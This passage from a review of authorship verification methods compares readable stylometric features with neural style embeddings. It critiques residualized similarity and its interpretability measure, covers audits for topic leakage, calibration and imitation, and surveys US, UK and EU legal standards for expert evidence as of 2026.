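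The score may also change just because the text was edited, whichever feature the edit targeted. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited AI drafts to sound more like themselves. The number of characters they changed had a correlation of 0.317 with the change in similarity between the drafts and their own writing, as measured by a style embedding. An edit test therefore needs a control edit of about the same size that leaves the named feature unchanged.

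Editing the vector directly avoids rewriting the text. *iBERT* (2025) builds each embedding from separate components, and removing one linked to a style reduced the distance between opposite styles by up to 66%. This shows that the component holds style information, but an expert would still have to show which words in a letter activate it.

Suppose the embeddings of two letters have a cosine of 0.80, and an explanation attributes much of this to missing apostrophes. It predicts that restoring them in one letter would lower the cosine to about 0.70, which would reduce the likelihood ratio from 7.4 to 2.7 under the calibration used earlier. To test this, the expert restores twelve apostrophes in one copy of the letter and changes twelve digits in dates and prices in another. If the cosine falls to 0.71 with the apostrophes restored but only to 0.79 with the digits changed, the result supports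 the explanation. If it falls to 0.77 in both cases, the network is probably responding to any change in the text.

Testing a single pair of texts can't show whether the explanation is right, because any one of several shared habits may be enough to keep the similarity high. If both letters also have *i* for *I*, that habit alone might keep the cosine near 0.80 after the expert restores the apostrophes, and the explanation would seem wrong even though apostrophes matter. The expert would have to correct each habit alone, then both together, and repeat this with many other pairs.

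## Systems that add a neural correction to a readable score

A developer can start with a readable score and use a network to adjust it, instead of explaining a network's score afterwards. Zeng and colleagues call their version residualized similarity. Their first prediction is the cosine similarity between two texts' Gram2Vec vectors, and their network predicts the residual, which is the error in that first prediction.

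The system first computes z-scores for both texts, using the dataset they come from as the reference corpus. The cosine between them, *s*, is the readable score. In training, the label *y* is 1 for a same-author pair and −1 for a different-author pair, so the error in the readable score is *y* − *s*. The network predicts this error from both texts, and its prediction, *r*, is the correction. The system outputs "same author" if *s* + *r* is above a threshold. For the lightsaber duel and the rats, *s* is 0.09 and *r* is 0.29. The total of 0.38 is below the threshold of 0.5, so the system outputs "different authors".

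### What training rewards

Training minimises the average of (*r* − (*y* − *s*))², the squared difference between the predicted and the actual error. The duel and the rats have different authors, so the actual error is −1 − 0.09 = −1.09. The network predicted 0.29, which moved the score in the wrong direction, though not far enough to change the verdict. It couldn't have predicted −1.09, because its last step keeps every correction between −1 and 1.

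Zeng and colleagues expect the correction to be small when the readable system is likely to be right. Their formula doesn't make this more likely, because it uses the readable score's distance from 1 or −1 instead of its distance from the threshold. Gram2Vec alone was right about the pair of texts on the duel and the rats, but training on such a pair would still move the correction toward a large negative value.

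The same formula can be written as (*s* + *r* − *y*)², so the training loss depends only on how close the total, *s* + *r*, is to the correct answer, *y*. Suppose the network correctly estimates a 90% chance that two texts share an author. The total with the smallest expected squared error is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. To reach that total, the correction must be 0.6 if the readable score is 0.2, and 0.9 if the readable score is −0.1. If the network can work out the readable score, training therefore pushes it to cancel that score and substitute its own estimate, as far as the limit on the correction allows.

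### Accuracy with and without the correction

Zeng and colleagues tested the method on Reddit comments, Amazon reviews, paragraphs of fan fiction and Russian comments from the website Pikabu. Each set had 50,000 pairs of texts for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. In half of the pairs, both texts were by the same author. The table gives the AUCs with LUAR as the network, or a Russian version of LUAR for Pikabu.

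| Texts | Gram2Vec alone | Gram2Vec with correction | LUAR alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Amazon | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Fan fiction | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Pikabu | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The correction greatly improves on Gram2Vec alone and brings the combined system close to LUAR. Zeng and colleagues also tried six other networks on the English texts. Across all seven networks and three English datasets, the network alone had the higher AUC in 17 of 21 comparisons, the combined system in three, and one was a tie. Zeng and colleagues saw no clear pattern, but these figures suggest that the network alone usually does better. The average loss from using the combined system is only about 0.02, which may be acceptable in exchange for a partly readable score. However, a weak network can make the score less accurate. With a general-purpose sentence encoder, the combined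 system's AUC on Reddit was 0.62, slightly below that of Gram2Vec alone.

How well the correction works also depends heavily on the kind of text it was trained on. Training on fan fiction raised the AUC for fan fiction from 0.69 to 0.87, but training on Reddit or Amazon raised it only to 0.71 or 0.72. A correction trained on English Reddit comments lowered the AUC for the Russian comments from 0.65 to 0.62. In a case with an unusual kind of text, such as a ransom note, the correction might therefore make an expert's score less readable without improving it much.

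Two further experiments fit the idea that the network largely replaces the readable score. In the main version, an attention layer combines the network's embeddings with the Gram2Vec vectors of both texts. (Zeng and colleagues write that this step applies only during training, but don't explain how the network then computes a correction without it.) When the network received only its own embeddings, the AUCs fell to 0.73 on Reddit, 0.84 on Amazon and 0.74 on fan fiction. Attaching the Gram2Vec vectors to the embeddings without the attention layer gave 0.73, 0.85 and 0.77. Part of the reason may be that a network can't cancel the features' score if it doesn't receive the features. The attention layer may also help because it compares vectors by multiplying them, much as the cosine does. The best version therefore uses the readable features in the correction too, where their effect can't be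 read.

The other experiment replaced Gram2Vec with ELFEN, the package that includes emotion and readability scores. ELFEN alone had AUCs of 0.59, 0.71 and 0.66. With a correction it reached 0.80, 0.90 and 0.88, almost the same as the Gram2Vec version. Combining both feature sets gave 0.80, 0.88 and 0.86. Zeng and colleagues count this as a success because the method can improve more than one readable system. But it also means that the choice of features determines the explanation and hardly affects accuracy, as with the three Enron models.

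### Interpretability confidence

To show how far a verdict rests on readable features, Zeng and colleagues propose a measure they call interpretability confidence. For a same-author verdict it is

(1 + *s*) / (1 + *s* + |*r*|)

and for a different-author verdict it is

(1 − *s*) / (1 − *s* + |*r*|).

The readable score's contribution is its distance from −1, the lowest possible cosine, in the first formula and its distance from 1 in the second. Both formulas compare that distance with the size of the correction. For the duel and the rats, the measure is 0.91 / (0.91 + 0.29) = 0.76.

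Their second case is a pair of fan fiction passages by the same author. In one, a boy called Roxas hears a voice connected to a mirror, and in the other, two characters discuss a demon kept in the glass. The readable score is 0.20, which is below the threshold, so the verdict is wrong. The correction of 0.82 raises the total to 1.02 and reverses the verdict. The measure is 1.20 / (1.20 + 0.82) = 0.59, which Zeng and colleagues call moderately high.

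Without the correction, the verdict in the Roxas case would have been the opposite, although the value of 0.59 could suggest that readable features account for most of it. Most of that value comes from measuring the readable score from −1 rather than 0. A cosine of 0 means that the features show no overall similarity or dissimilarity, yet the formula counts it as a contribution of 1. If the readable score were 0 and the correction 0.6, the network would have supplied the entire total, but the measure would be 1 / 1.6 = 0.625, higher than in the Roxas case. Measured from 0, the readable part of the Roxas total is 0.20 out of 1.02, or about 20%.

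The limit on the correction also keeps the measure high. For a same-author verdict with a readable score of 0 or more, the credit is at least 1 and the correction is at most 1, so the measure can't fall below 0.5. The same is true of a different-author verdict with a readable score of 0 or less. On Reddit, most predictions scored above 0.5 and the average was 0.65, which Zeng and colleagues take as a sign that the system keeps a useful amount of interpretability. But the average would also be 0.65 if the features contributed nothing, with every readable score at 0, and each correction were 0.54 in either direction.

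The measure also ignores the direction of the correction. In the duel case, the correction worked against the verdict, which the readable score alone would have reached more clearly. A correction of −0.29, which would have supported the verdict, would also have given 0.76. If the threshold were lowered to 0.3, the total of 0.38 would give a wrong same-author verdict, although Gram2Vec alone would give the right one. The measure would still rise to 1.09 / 1.38 = 0.79.

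So the number compares the size of the correction with the readable score's distance from one end of the scale, and it doesn't show which part decided the verdict. Zeng and colleagues reply that features the two texts share can still help to explain a reversed verdict, because they contributed to the final score. In the Roxas total, the features did contribute 0.20, and the correction contributed 0.82. Removing the features' contribution would leave the verdict unchanged, but removing the correction would reverse it.

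The correction of 0.82 has no explanation. Both passages are about someone in a mirror or a piece of glass and seem to come from the same story, so the network may have relied on topic. If it did, neither the measure nor the list of features would show it.

### Switching the network off

A more direct test is to remove the opaque part and see whether the verdict changes. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) applies this test to image classifiers that detect named concepts, such as whiskers or a tail, and also pass unnamed information to the final decision through a side channel. It measures the share of verdicts that stay the same when the side channel no longer carries information about the image.

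By this standard, the verdict on the duel survives but the one on Roxas doesn't. Zeng and colleagues report these two cases, but not how often the correction reversed the verdict among the 10,000 test pairs. That count should use a separate threshold for the readable score, since even the same-author Roxas pair reached only 0.20.

Debot and Marra found that models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel, even in a task where the named concepts were sufficient. They added a training penalty for disagreement between the verdicts with and without the side channel. In one model that judged from photographs whether a celebrity was young, the penalty moved much of the weight from unnamed inputs to concepts such as grey hair, and accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%. They tested images rather than writing, so the loss of accuracy in authorship verification could be quite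 different.

A similar penalty would be easy to add to residualized similarity. Suppose training minimised (*s* + *r* − *y*)² + λ*r*², where λ sets how strongly large corrections are penalised. If the network's own estimate is 0.8 and the readable score is 0.2, the best correction with λ = 0 is 0.6, for a total of 0.8. With λ = 1, the best correction is 0.3, for a total of 0.5, halfway between the two. The readable score then affects the total even if the network can predict that score.

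Another option is to combine the Gram2Vec and LUAR cosine similarities with fixed weights, as Zeng, Sclafani and Rambow did. LUAR is trained without the Gram2Vec score, so nothing in that training rewards cancelling it, and an expert can state the weight of each part.

### Which features the reader sees

Zeng and colleagues show the user only five of Gram2Vec's features. For a different-author verdict, their system ranks features by the absolute difference between the two texts' z-scores, not by the products of those z-scores, which make up the cosine. The table shows the features it chose for the duel and the rats, along with the products.

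| Feature | Duel | Rats | Difference | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *further* | −0.1 | 5.3 | 5.4 | −0.5 |
| Adjective, then proper noun | 3.8 | −0.3 | 4.1 | −1.1 |
| Punctuation, then determiner | 3.4 | −0.4 | 3.8 | −1.4 |
| Indefinite forms | 2.4 | −0.4 | 2.8 | −1.0 |
| *when* | −0.4 | 2.2 | 2.6 | −0.9 |

*Further* ranks first by difference but last by product, because the duel passage is close to average on it. A feature with z-scores of 1.2 and −1.2 would miss the list because its difference is only 2.4, although its product of −1.4 would be as large as any in the table. The rule could even list a feature that is strong evidence *for* a common author in this calculation. Z-scores of 6 and 3 have a product of +18, but they differ by 3, which is enough for fourth place.

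All five products in the table are negative, but the cosine is slightly positive, so the features not listed must have outweighed these five. The table shows only features that lowered the score, and a reader can't tell from it which ones made the score positive.

For a same-author verdict, the rule scores each feature as |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| − |*v*₁ − *v*₂|, where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are its z-scores in the two texts. The score is twice the smaller absolute value if the z-scores have the same sign, and 0 otherwise. This rule works better because it never selects a feature that counted against the match. For the Roxas pair, it ranks the five features in almost the same order as their products would. But it can still leave out important features. Commas were selected with a z-score of −1.7 in both texts, which gives a score of 3.4 and a product of 2.9. A feature with z-scores of 1.5 and 6 would rank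 below commas because it would score only 3.0, although its product is 9.

Two of the five features for this pair, passive sentences and passive subjects, largely record the same clauses, so the list contains less varied evidence than it appears to. Ranking by product would not remove this overlap, but it would make the list match the calculation. Zeng and colleagues say that they are not proposing a complete explanation system and leave open which features to show, so a later version could change the selection rule without retraining.

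### Style features inside a network

Residualized similarity keeps the readable score as a separate term, but other systems put readable features and embeddings into the same network, which makes it much harder to tell what the features contributed. *Combining style and semantics for robust authorship verification* (van Leeuwen, Bhulai and van der Mei, 2025) attaches six style features to a RoBERTa embedding of each blog post. The features are reading ease, average sentence length, average word length, the numbers of nouns and verbs, and the share of very common words.

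Van Leeuwen and colleagues tried three networks, with and without the features. Adding the features raised the F1 score from 0.709 to 0.723 in one network, from 0.679 to 0.691 in another and from 0.663 to 0.694 in the third. Accuracy rose slightly in two networks and fell slightly in the other. The features therefore seem to help a little as a group, but the comparison can't show which of them affected a particular verdict. The researchers acknowledge that they did not analyse the contributions of individual features.

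Such an analysis would be difficult because the network mixes its inputs. Suppose one unit in its first layer computes 2*d* − *e* and outputs 0 if the result is negative, where *d* is the difference in sentence length and *e* is the difference on one embedding coordinate. If *e* is 0, raising *d* from 1 to 2 raises the output from 2 to 4. If *e* is 5, the same change has no effect. The effect of sentence length therefore depends on *e*, which nobody can interpret. The real network has thousands of such units, followed by more layers that mix their outputs.

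*Cross-domain authorship verification with feature interaction networks* (van Leeuwen, Bhulai and van der Mei, 2026) describes a later system that gives the network both texts' vectors, their absolute differences and their products. The researchers tested it on pairs that combined two kinds of text, such as an email and a text message, by people who were not in the training data. The AUC was 0.640 on this task, which is hard partly because the text messages averaged only 37 characters. The system wrongly accepted 2,281 of the 3,400 different-author pairs and wrongly rejected 533 of the 3,400 same-author pairs.

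The researchers link the false matches partly to their training method, which deliberately included different-author pairs with similar embeddings. They broke down the errors by kind of text, author and embedding similarity, but not by style feature. Someone the system wrongly matched to a threatening message could learn that such errors are common, but not whether sentence length, punctuation or the embedding caused this one.

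### Separate vectors for style and content

Man and colleagues try to remove content from the score by using separate encoders for style and content and ranking candidate authors by the cosine similarity of the style vectors alone. During training, a language model has to reconstruct each text from its style and content vectors, which encourages the encoders to preserve enough information across the two. Given a pair of style vectors, the same language model also has to output whether the authors are the same, with an explanation. It does the same for content with pairs of content vectors.

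The design works well for searching. In a test on five collections, including board game reviews, news articles and tutorials, the right author was among the top eight candidates for 72.2% of queries, compared with 41.8% for LUAR. A version with one encoder instead of two reached 58.3%. Replacing the explanations with a plain same-or-different classifier gave 65.4%, so learning to write explanations seems to have improved the vectors. The explanations could still misdescribe how the system compares two texts, because learning to write them can improve the vectors even if they are inaccurate.

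The one example that Man and colleagues publish raises a further doubt. The explanation of two recipe reviews by the same person quotes phrases such as "to die for" and mentions chicken, beans and lemon juice. According to the published prompts, the language model receives only the two style vectors, not the reviews, when it writes about style. If so, the vectors must still contain a good deal of content, which the design was meant to prevent. If the model did receive the reviews, its explanation may describe them rather than the vectors.

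The explanation also cites a note at the end of each review, which begins "Made for" and then gives the name of an event and a date. This could be a personal habit or a custom among the recipe site's users. The cosine of the style vectors doesn't show which it is, and the explanation doesn't attribute any part of the score to the notes. An expert would have to delete the notes from both reviews and recompute the cosine to find out whether they affected the score.

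## What an outside auditor can check

What an outside auditor can check depends on their access as well as on the kind of system. An auditor who has the model could delete the "Made for" notes from two recipe reviews and recompute the cosine similarity between them in a few minutes, but one who has only the verdict couldn't run this test.

The table lists eight checks that an opposing expert might make. It compares a logistic regression on named features with a calibrated cosine similarity from a network such as LUAR.

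| Check | Readable features | Learned embedding | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the inputs | Yes, with the texts, feature definitions, parser version and reference averages | Only by running the network again | A count or z-score comes out different |
| Reproduce the score | Yes, by hand, with the weights and intercept | Yes, with the same model version and settings | The score changes by more than rounding |
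| Find the decisive evidence | Yes, from the contributions, with care over overlapping features | Only by editing the texts and rerunning the network | Removing the supposed evidence leaves the score unchanged |
| Detect topic leakage | Partly by reading feature names, then by testing | Only by testing | Accuracy falls when topic gives no help |
| Compare groups of writers | Yes, with labelled texts from each group | Same | One group gets more false matches |
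| Test on texts like those in the case | Yes, with labelled texts of that kind | Same | Errors rise well above the published rate |
| Check calibration | Yes, with pairs that played no part in fitting | Same | Ratios are stronger than the results justify |
| Detect imitation or disguise | Partly, if some habits match and others don't | Only by testing on known imitations | An imitation gets a high likelihood ratio |

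An auditor can recompute a verdict and find what determined it much more easily with readable features than with learned embeddings. Most of the other checks need test texts by known authors, and an auditor who can run the system can do these checks with either method.

### What access the auditor needs

An auditor who has only the two letters and the expert's report can recount the commas and passives if the report lists their contributions. But if the report gives only a cosine similarity of 0.80, the auditor can't confirm or refute that figure from the letters.

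An auditor who can submit texts to the network can reproduce the score, then restore missing apostrophes or delete a signature line and see whether the score changes. Having the network's weights is better, because the auditor can then run thousands of test pairs without asking permission or revealing which weakness they suspect.

An auditor with access to the training data can check whether it includes the test texts. Rivera Soto and colleagues warn that style embeddings may have been trained on some public test texts. StyleDistance, one of the best models in their benchmark *STEB*, had been trained on two of the eleven datasets that test whether an embedding ignores content. Across all eleven, it scored about 12 percentage points higher than the embedding by Wegmann and colleagues, but only about 2 points higher when the researchers left out those two. An auditor who can't see the training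 data can avoid this problem by testing on texts written after the network's release.

### Tests for topic leakage

An auditor can test for topic leakage by hiding the content words. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* describes masking varying proportions of the nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs in a network's training texts while preserving the syntax, then comparing how well this network and one trained on the original texts rank candidate authors. If the network trained on masked texts still does well, it has learned something besides vocabulary. But this shows only that such a network can learn style. The network trained on the original texts may still rely on topic, and the auditor usually has to assess that network's decisions.

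Masking one class of word at a time gives more detail. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023), a survey, reports results on *Guardian* articles for a model that predicts each character from the preceding ones. When the topics changed between training and testing, masking common nouns lowered accuracy only slightly, from 70.4% to 69.1%, while masking proper nouns raised it from 70.4% to 80.3%. When the genre changed, masking proper nouns raised accuracy from 69.8% to 82.6%. Names seem to have misled the model more than other topic words did, perhaps because two columnists who write about the same politician repeat the same name.

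Another approach keeps the texts unchanged but selects the pairs so that texts on the same topic often have different authors. This control can fail. *Authorship identification under domain shift* cites work by Sawatphol and colleagues in which TopicFit, a model that uses only content-bearing words, reached an AUC of 0.95 even on topic-controlled samples from a PAN collection. Either topic still helped predict authorship in those samples, or the content words reflected style, as when one person always writes *sofa* and another *couch*. The survey treats such a score as a reason to check the test set, which seems right. An auditor can score the expert's own validation pairs using content words alone. If that works almost as well as the expert's system, the validation can't show that the system relies on style.

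*STEB* grades pairs of texts by how much topic helps in judging whether they share an author. Topic can help with the easy and medium pairs, but not with the hard ones. Rivera Soto and colleagues took the pairs from PAN's 2022 to 2026 tasks on finding changes of author within a document. The table gives AUCs for five of the embeddings.

| Embedding | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
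| LUAR (MUD version) | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| LISA | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Wegmann and colleagues | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| StyleDistance | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

LUAR scores well above the embedding by Wegmann and colleagues on easy pairs but below it on hard ones. The two models at the bottom of the table, whose developers trained them to separate style from topic, drop about half as much as LUAR between easy and hard pairs. LUAR's AUC of 0.87 alone would badly mislead a court about how it performs when two people write about the same topic. Even the best score on hard pairs, 0.66, is poor, though the three sets may differ in more than topic.

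LISA loses the most and ends up slightly below chance, although its features are plain English statements about style. Readable names evidently don't prevent leakage when a model assigns the scores. An auditor can do more with counted features. The sequence *nur* in the student-essay model looked suspicious because of its name, and an auditor could remove its term and recompute a disputed verdict immediately. But reading the names isn't enough, because the Greek words for *not* and *will* look harmless and their frequencies still varied with topic.

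*STEB* also has a test in which a model must put texts in the same stylistic order as a reference set, while ignoring an extra text that shares their topic but not their style. StyleDistance got 44% right, the embedding by Wegmann and colleagues 34% and LUAR 21%. Simple counts of surface features and word classes got 26%, and function words got 15%. Function words are among the features least tied to topic, so they probably scored low because they miss many of the styles in the test. An auditor therefore can't assume that a low score on this test was caused by topic.

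### Error rates for different groups of writers

No published study seems to compare verification error rates for first- and second-language writers. The closest figures come from student texts studied by Oliveira and colleagues, where the AUC was lower for Swedish students of English than for Australian students. The tasks and texts also differed, so we can't attribute the gap to language background. *STEB* includes nine datasets on demographic groups and three on dialects, but these test whether an embedding recognises the group, not how often a verifier mistakes one member for another.

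The choice of reference corpus can affect how alike two texts appear. Suppose two people whose first language has no articles both leave out *the*, and both score −2.5 on it against a reference corpus of first-language writers. The product of their scores in a cosine calculation is +6.25, which makes the texts look much more alike. Against a reference corpus of people with the same first language, both might score about 0.1, and the product would be close to zero. The shared habit is evidence of the writers' first language, but very weak evidence that they are the same person.

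The developer of a logistic regression that uses only differences would need to add a product term or recalibrate the scores on pairs from the right group. Changing the reference corpus would not help, because the difference on *the* is zero with either corpus. For an embedding, recalibrating is easier than retraining the network.

To measure false matches among second-language writers, the auditor should pair them with each other. Pairing them with first-language writers would make the different-author pairs too easy to tell apart. The test also has to be fairly large. If the false-match rate is 10% in one group and 20% in the other, the margin of error on the 10-point gap is about 10 points either way with 100 different-author pairs in each group, and about 5 points with 400.

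### Texts like those in the case

A published error rate applies to the kind of text it was measured on. Barlow and colleagues want validation pairs to resemble the case as closely as possible, but threatening letters are rare, and an expert who also tries to match dialect may end up with too few texts. An auditor can still test the effect of some mismatches. If the disputed letter has 150 words and the validation used 900-word emails, the auditor can cut the emails to 150 words and see how much Cllr rises.

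The choice of different-author pairs is easier to overlook. An expert can pair texts by random other people with the disputed letter or with the suspect's known writing, or can use only authors who have nothing to do with the case. Barlow and colleagues warn that these choices can give systematically different likelihood ratios. If the disputed letter is in a plain style that many people share, pairing it with other people's texts would produce many high scores, so the suspect's high score would be weak evidence. If the suspect's known letters are more unusual, pairing those with other people's texts would produce low scores, and the suspect's same score would look like much stronger evidence. Little research shows which choice is best for authorship, so an auditor should ask for results from more than one.

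The auditor can check calibration by comparing the likelihood ratios with how often the pairs actually share an author. In a test with equal numbers of same-author and different-author pairs, about 80% of the pairs with a ratio near 4 should have the same author. If 200 pairs get that ratio and only 120 have the same author, the ratio should have been 120/80, or 1.5.

Very large likelihood ratios are harder to check. If none of 300 different-author pairs scores as high as the disputed pair, the true rate of such scores could still be about 1%. Even if every same-author pair scored that high, the test by itself would support a ratio of only about 100. An expert who reports a ratio of a million is extrapolating from a fitted curve, whether the score came from readable features such as comma use or from a neural network.

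An auditor has less to check when a method involves fewer choices. Barlow and colleagues propose two formulas that turn LambdaG's raw score into a likelihood ratio without fitting a calibration model. One corrects for text length, and the other, the Hapax Correction, corrects for the amount of unique material relative to the text's size. In tests on fifteen collections, the Hapax Correction beat logistic regression calibration about 45% of the time, and when it lost, it was within 5% in 57% of cases. The formulas rely on LambdaG's score already having the form of a likelihood ratio, so they can't replace calibration for LUAR. An auditor would still need labelled pairs to check whether the corrected ratios suit the case.

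### Imitation and disguise

The ordinary tests rely on people writing naturally. In a real case, someone may have disguised their own style or imitated another person's to incriminate them. Writers can change their vocabulary fairly easily, but changing their grammar or letter frequencies is harder. A half-successful disguise might therefore produce conflicting contributions in a readable model, with word choice counting against the suspect being the author and grammar counting in favour. Such a conflict justifies a closer look but doesn't prove disguise, because an undisguised email and essay by the same person can differ in the same way.

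Language models have made it easy to imitate an author's style. *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* tested imitations by three models from 2024, which each rewrote 96 short texts about the same bus journey in each of the styles of Proust, Céline and Yourcenar. A classifier trained on character sequences from the real authors assigned 66.4% of the 864 imitations to the intended author, when guessing would give a third. The figure was lowest for GPT-4o's imitations, at 55.9%, and highest for Mistral's, at 76.0%. On real texts it hadn't seen, the classifier was right 96.6% of the time.

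The classifier had to choose one of the three authors, so an imitation of Proust needed only to be closer to Proust than to Céline or Yourcenar. A verifier can reject the imitation, which makes this result less alarming than it looks. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* reaches the more reassuring conclusion in its title. However, today's models are much more capable than those of 2024 and may well imitate people better.

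The French study also suggests that embeddings keep traces of the model that did the rewriting, which could help detect imitations, but its clustering results only weakly support this. The researchers sorted the texts into three clusters and measured purity, the share of texts that belong to the most common type in their cluster. Imitations make up 69% of the collection, so purity can't be lower than 0.69, the value if every text were put in one cluster. The reported average is 0.66, which is impossible if the calculation covered the whole collection as described.

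An auditor can test the system used in the case by asking a current language model to imitate the suspect's known letters and scoring the results. Suppose the system accepts 90% of the suspect's genuine letters and 30% of the imitations. Acceptance is then only three times as likely if the suspect wrote the letter as if someone forged it with such a model, however rarely the system accepts letters by ordinary writers. A forger can run the same test. If the coefficients are published, the forger can see which habits to copy, and if the network can be downloaded, the forger can keep editing until the cosine similarity is high enough.

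### Readable reasons or validated results

People who agree on all these checks can still disagree about which matter most. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues that a post-hoc explanation must sometimes be wrong, because one that always matched the original model could replace it. She also worries that wrong inputs to a complicated score can go unnoticed, and suggests that no opaque model should be used for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable one performs equally well. Zeng and colleagues take a similar view of authorship verification.

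Forensic scientists such as Geoffrey Stewart Morrison put more weight on whether a system has given well-calibrated likelihood ratios under conditions like those of the case. On this view, an expert who can explain every feature a method uses but has never tested it on short threatening letters doesn't know how far to trust its results for such letters. Morrison also wants methods to be transparent and reproducible, so his disagreement with Rudin is partly one of emphasis.

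In the Japanese blog study, the worst error on a same-author pair came from the counted features rather than the embeddings, which supports Morrison's concern. Anyone could have recomputed that likelihood ratio, but it would still have been badly wrong. The logistic regression's suspiciously high score on Stack Exchange is another reason for caution.

A validated error rate also can't show what produced a particular match. Suppose a system makes 5% errors on emails from which researchers had removed the signatures, and the police then use it to compare two emails that end with the same company disclaimer. The 5% is still correct for clean emails, but an auditor couldn't tell from it that the disclaimer produced this match. If the system counts n-grams, the disclaimer would probably appear among the largest contributions to the score. If it uses an embedding, the opposing expert would have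 to suspect the disclaimer, delete it and rerun the network.

Validation seems the more basic requirement, because without it nobody knows how strong the evidence is. But a defendant needs to contest one verdict, and a method's average performance doesn't show what went wrong in a particular case. Rudin's condition that the interpretable method perform as well as the alternative also looks easier to meet here than one might expect. LambdaG did at least as well as LUAR in its developers' tests, though these left out the largest recent encoders.

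### Legal standards in December 2026

Rule 702 governs expert testimony in US federal courts. The party calling the expert must show that the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. A 2023 amendment made explicit that the party must show each condition is more likely than not met. The rule doesn't require a readable model, but its last condition gives an opponent grounds to ask about the model's conclusion in the case at hand as well as its average error rate.

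The *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) confirms that Rule 702 already covers an expert who relies on AI. The rule leaves a gap for AI output that reaches the court without an expert. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives the example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT had identified the culprit (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, 2026). An officer who ran an authorship program and read out its answer would raise the same problem.

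Proposed Rule 707 would apply the standards of Rule 702 to such output. The revised draft that Furman presents would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. Under the accompanying draft note, courts would consider several of the checks in the table: whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether the system was validated in similar circumstances, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. They would also consider whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to the system.

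Under the draft note, a court should usually find a system's reliability unproven if nobody can explain how it reached its result. But the party offering the evidence could overcome this if an expert described the system's training and validation studies showed a low error rate. A court could therefore find an embedding reliable even if nobody knew what its coordinates meant.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is not in force. The advisory committee declined to advance it on 7 May 2026, and the committee above it did the same in early June, according to the timeline in Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible start more than three years away. The advisory committee scheduled a symposium for October to discuss, among other things, whether the rule is necessary. By early November, officials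 were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

The Forensic Science Regulator's statutory code took effect in England and Wales on 2 October 2023. It requires validated methods for the forensic activities it covers, and a court can take a breach into account. An authorship expert must first establish whether the code covers their comparison. Barlow and colleagues cite the Regulator's 2021 guidance in support of likelihood ratios. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that a judge told expert witnesses to be open about their use of AI, in line with a recommendation from the Civil Justice Council. If an expert discloses AI use, the other side knows there is something to audit, but the disclosure doesn't give them the weights or the validation data.

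The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI systems as high-risk if law enforcement authorities use them to evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal cases. Comparing two letters may or may not count as evaluating reliability. Developers of high-risk systems must use suitably representative data, build in logging, declare accuracy levels and enable users to interpret the output. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, subject to exceptions in EU or national law. The article doesn't define how to test whether an explanation matches the system's calculation, so a fluent post-hoc explanation might satisfy it even if it misdescribed that calculation.

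The original text applied the high-risk duties to uses of this kind from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A lawyer who wants to rely on these duties has to check the amended text for the date that applies to the case.
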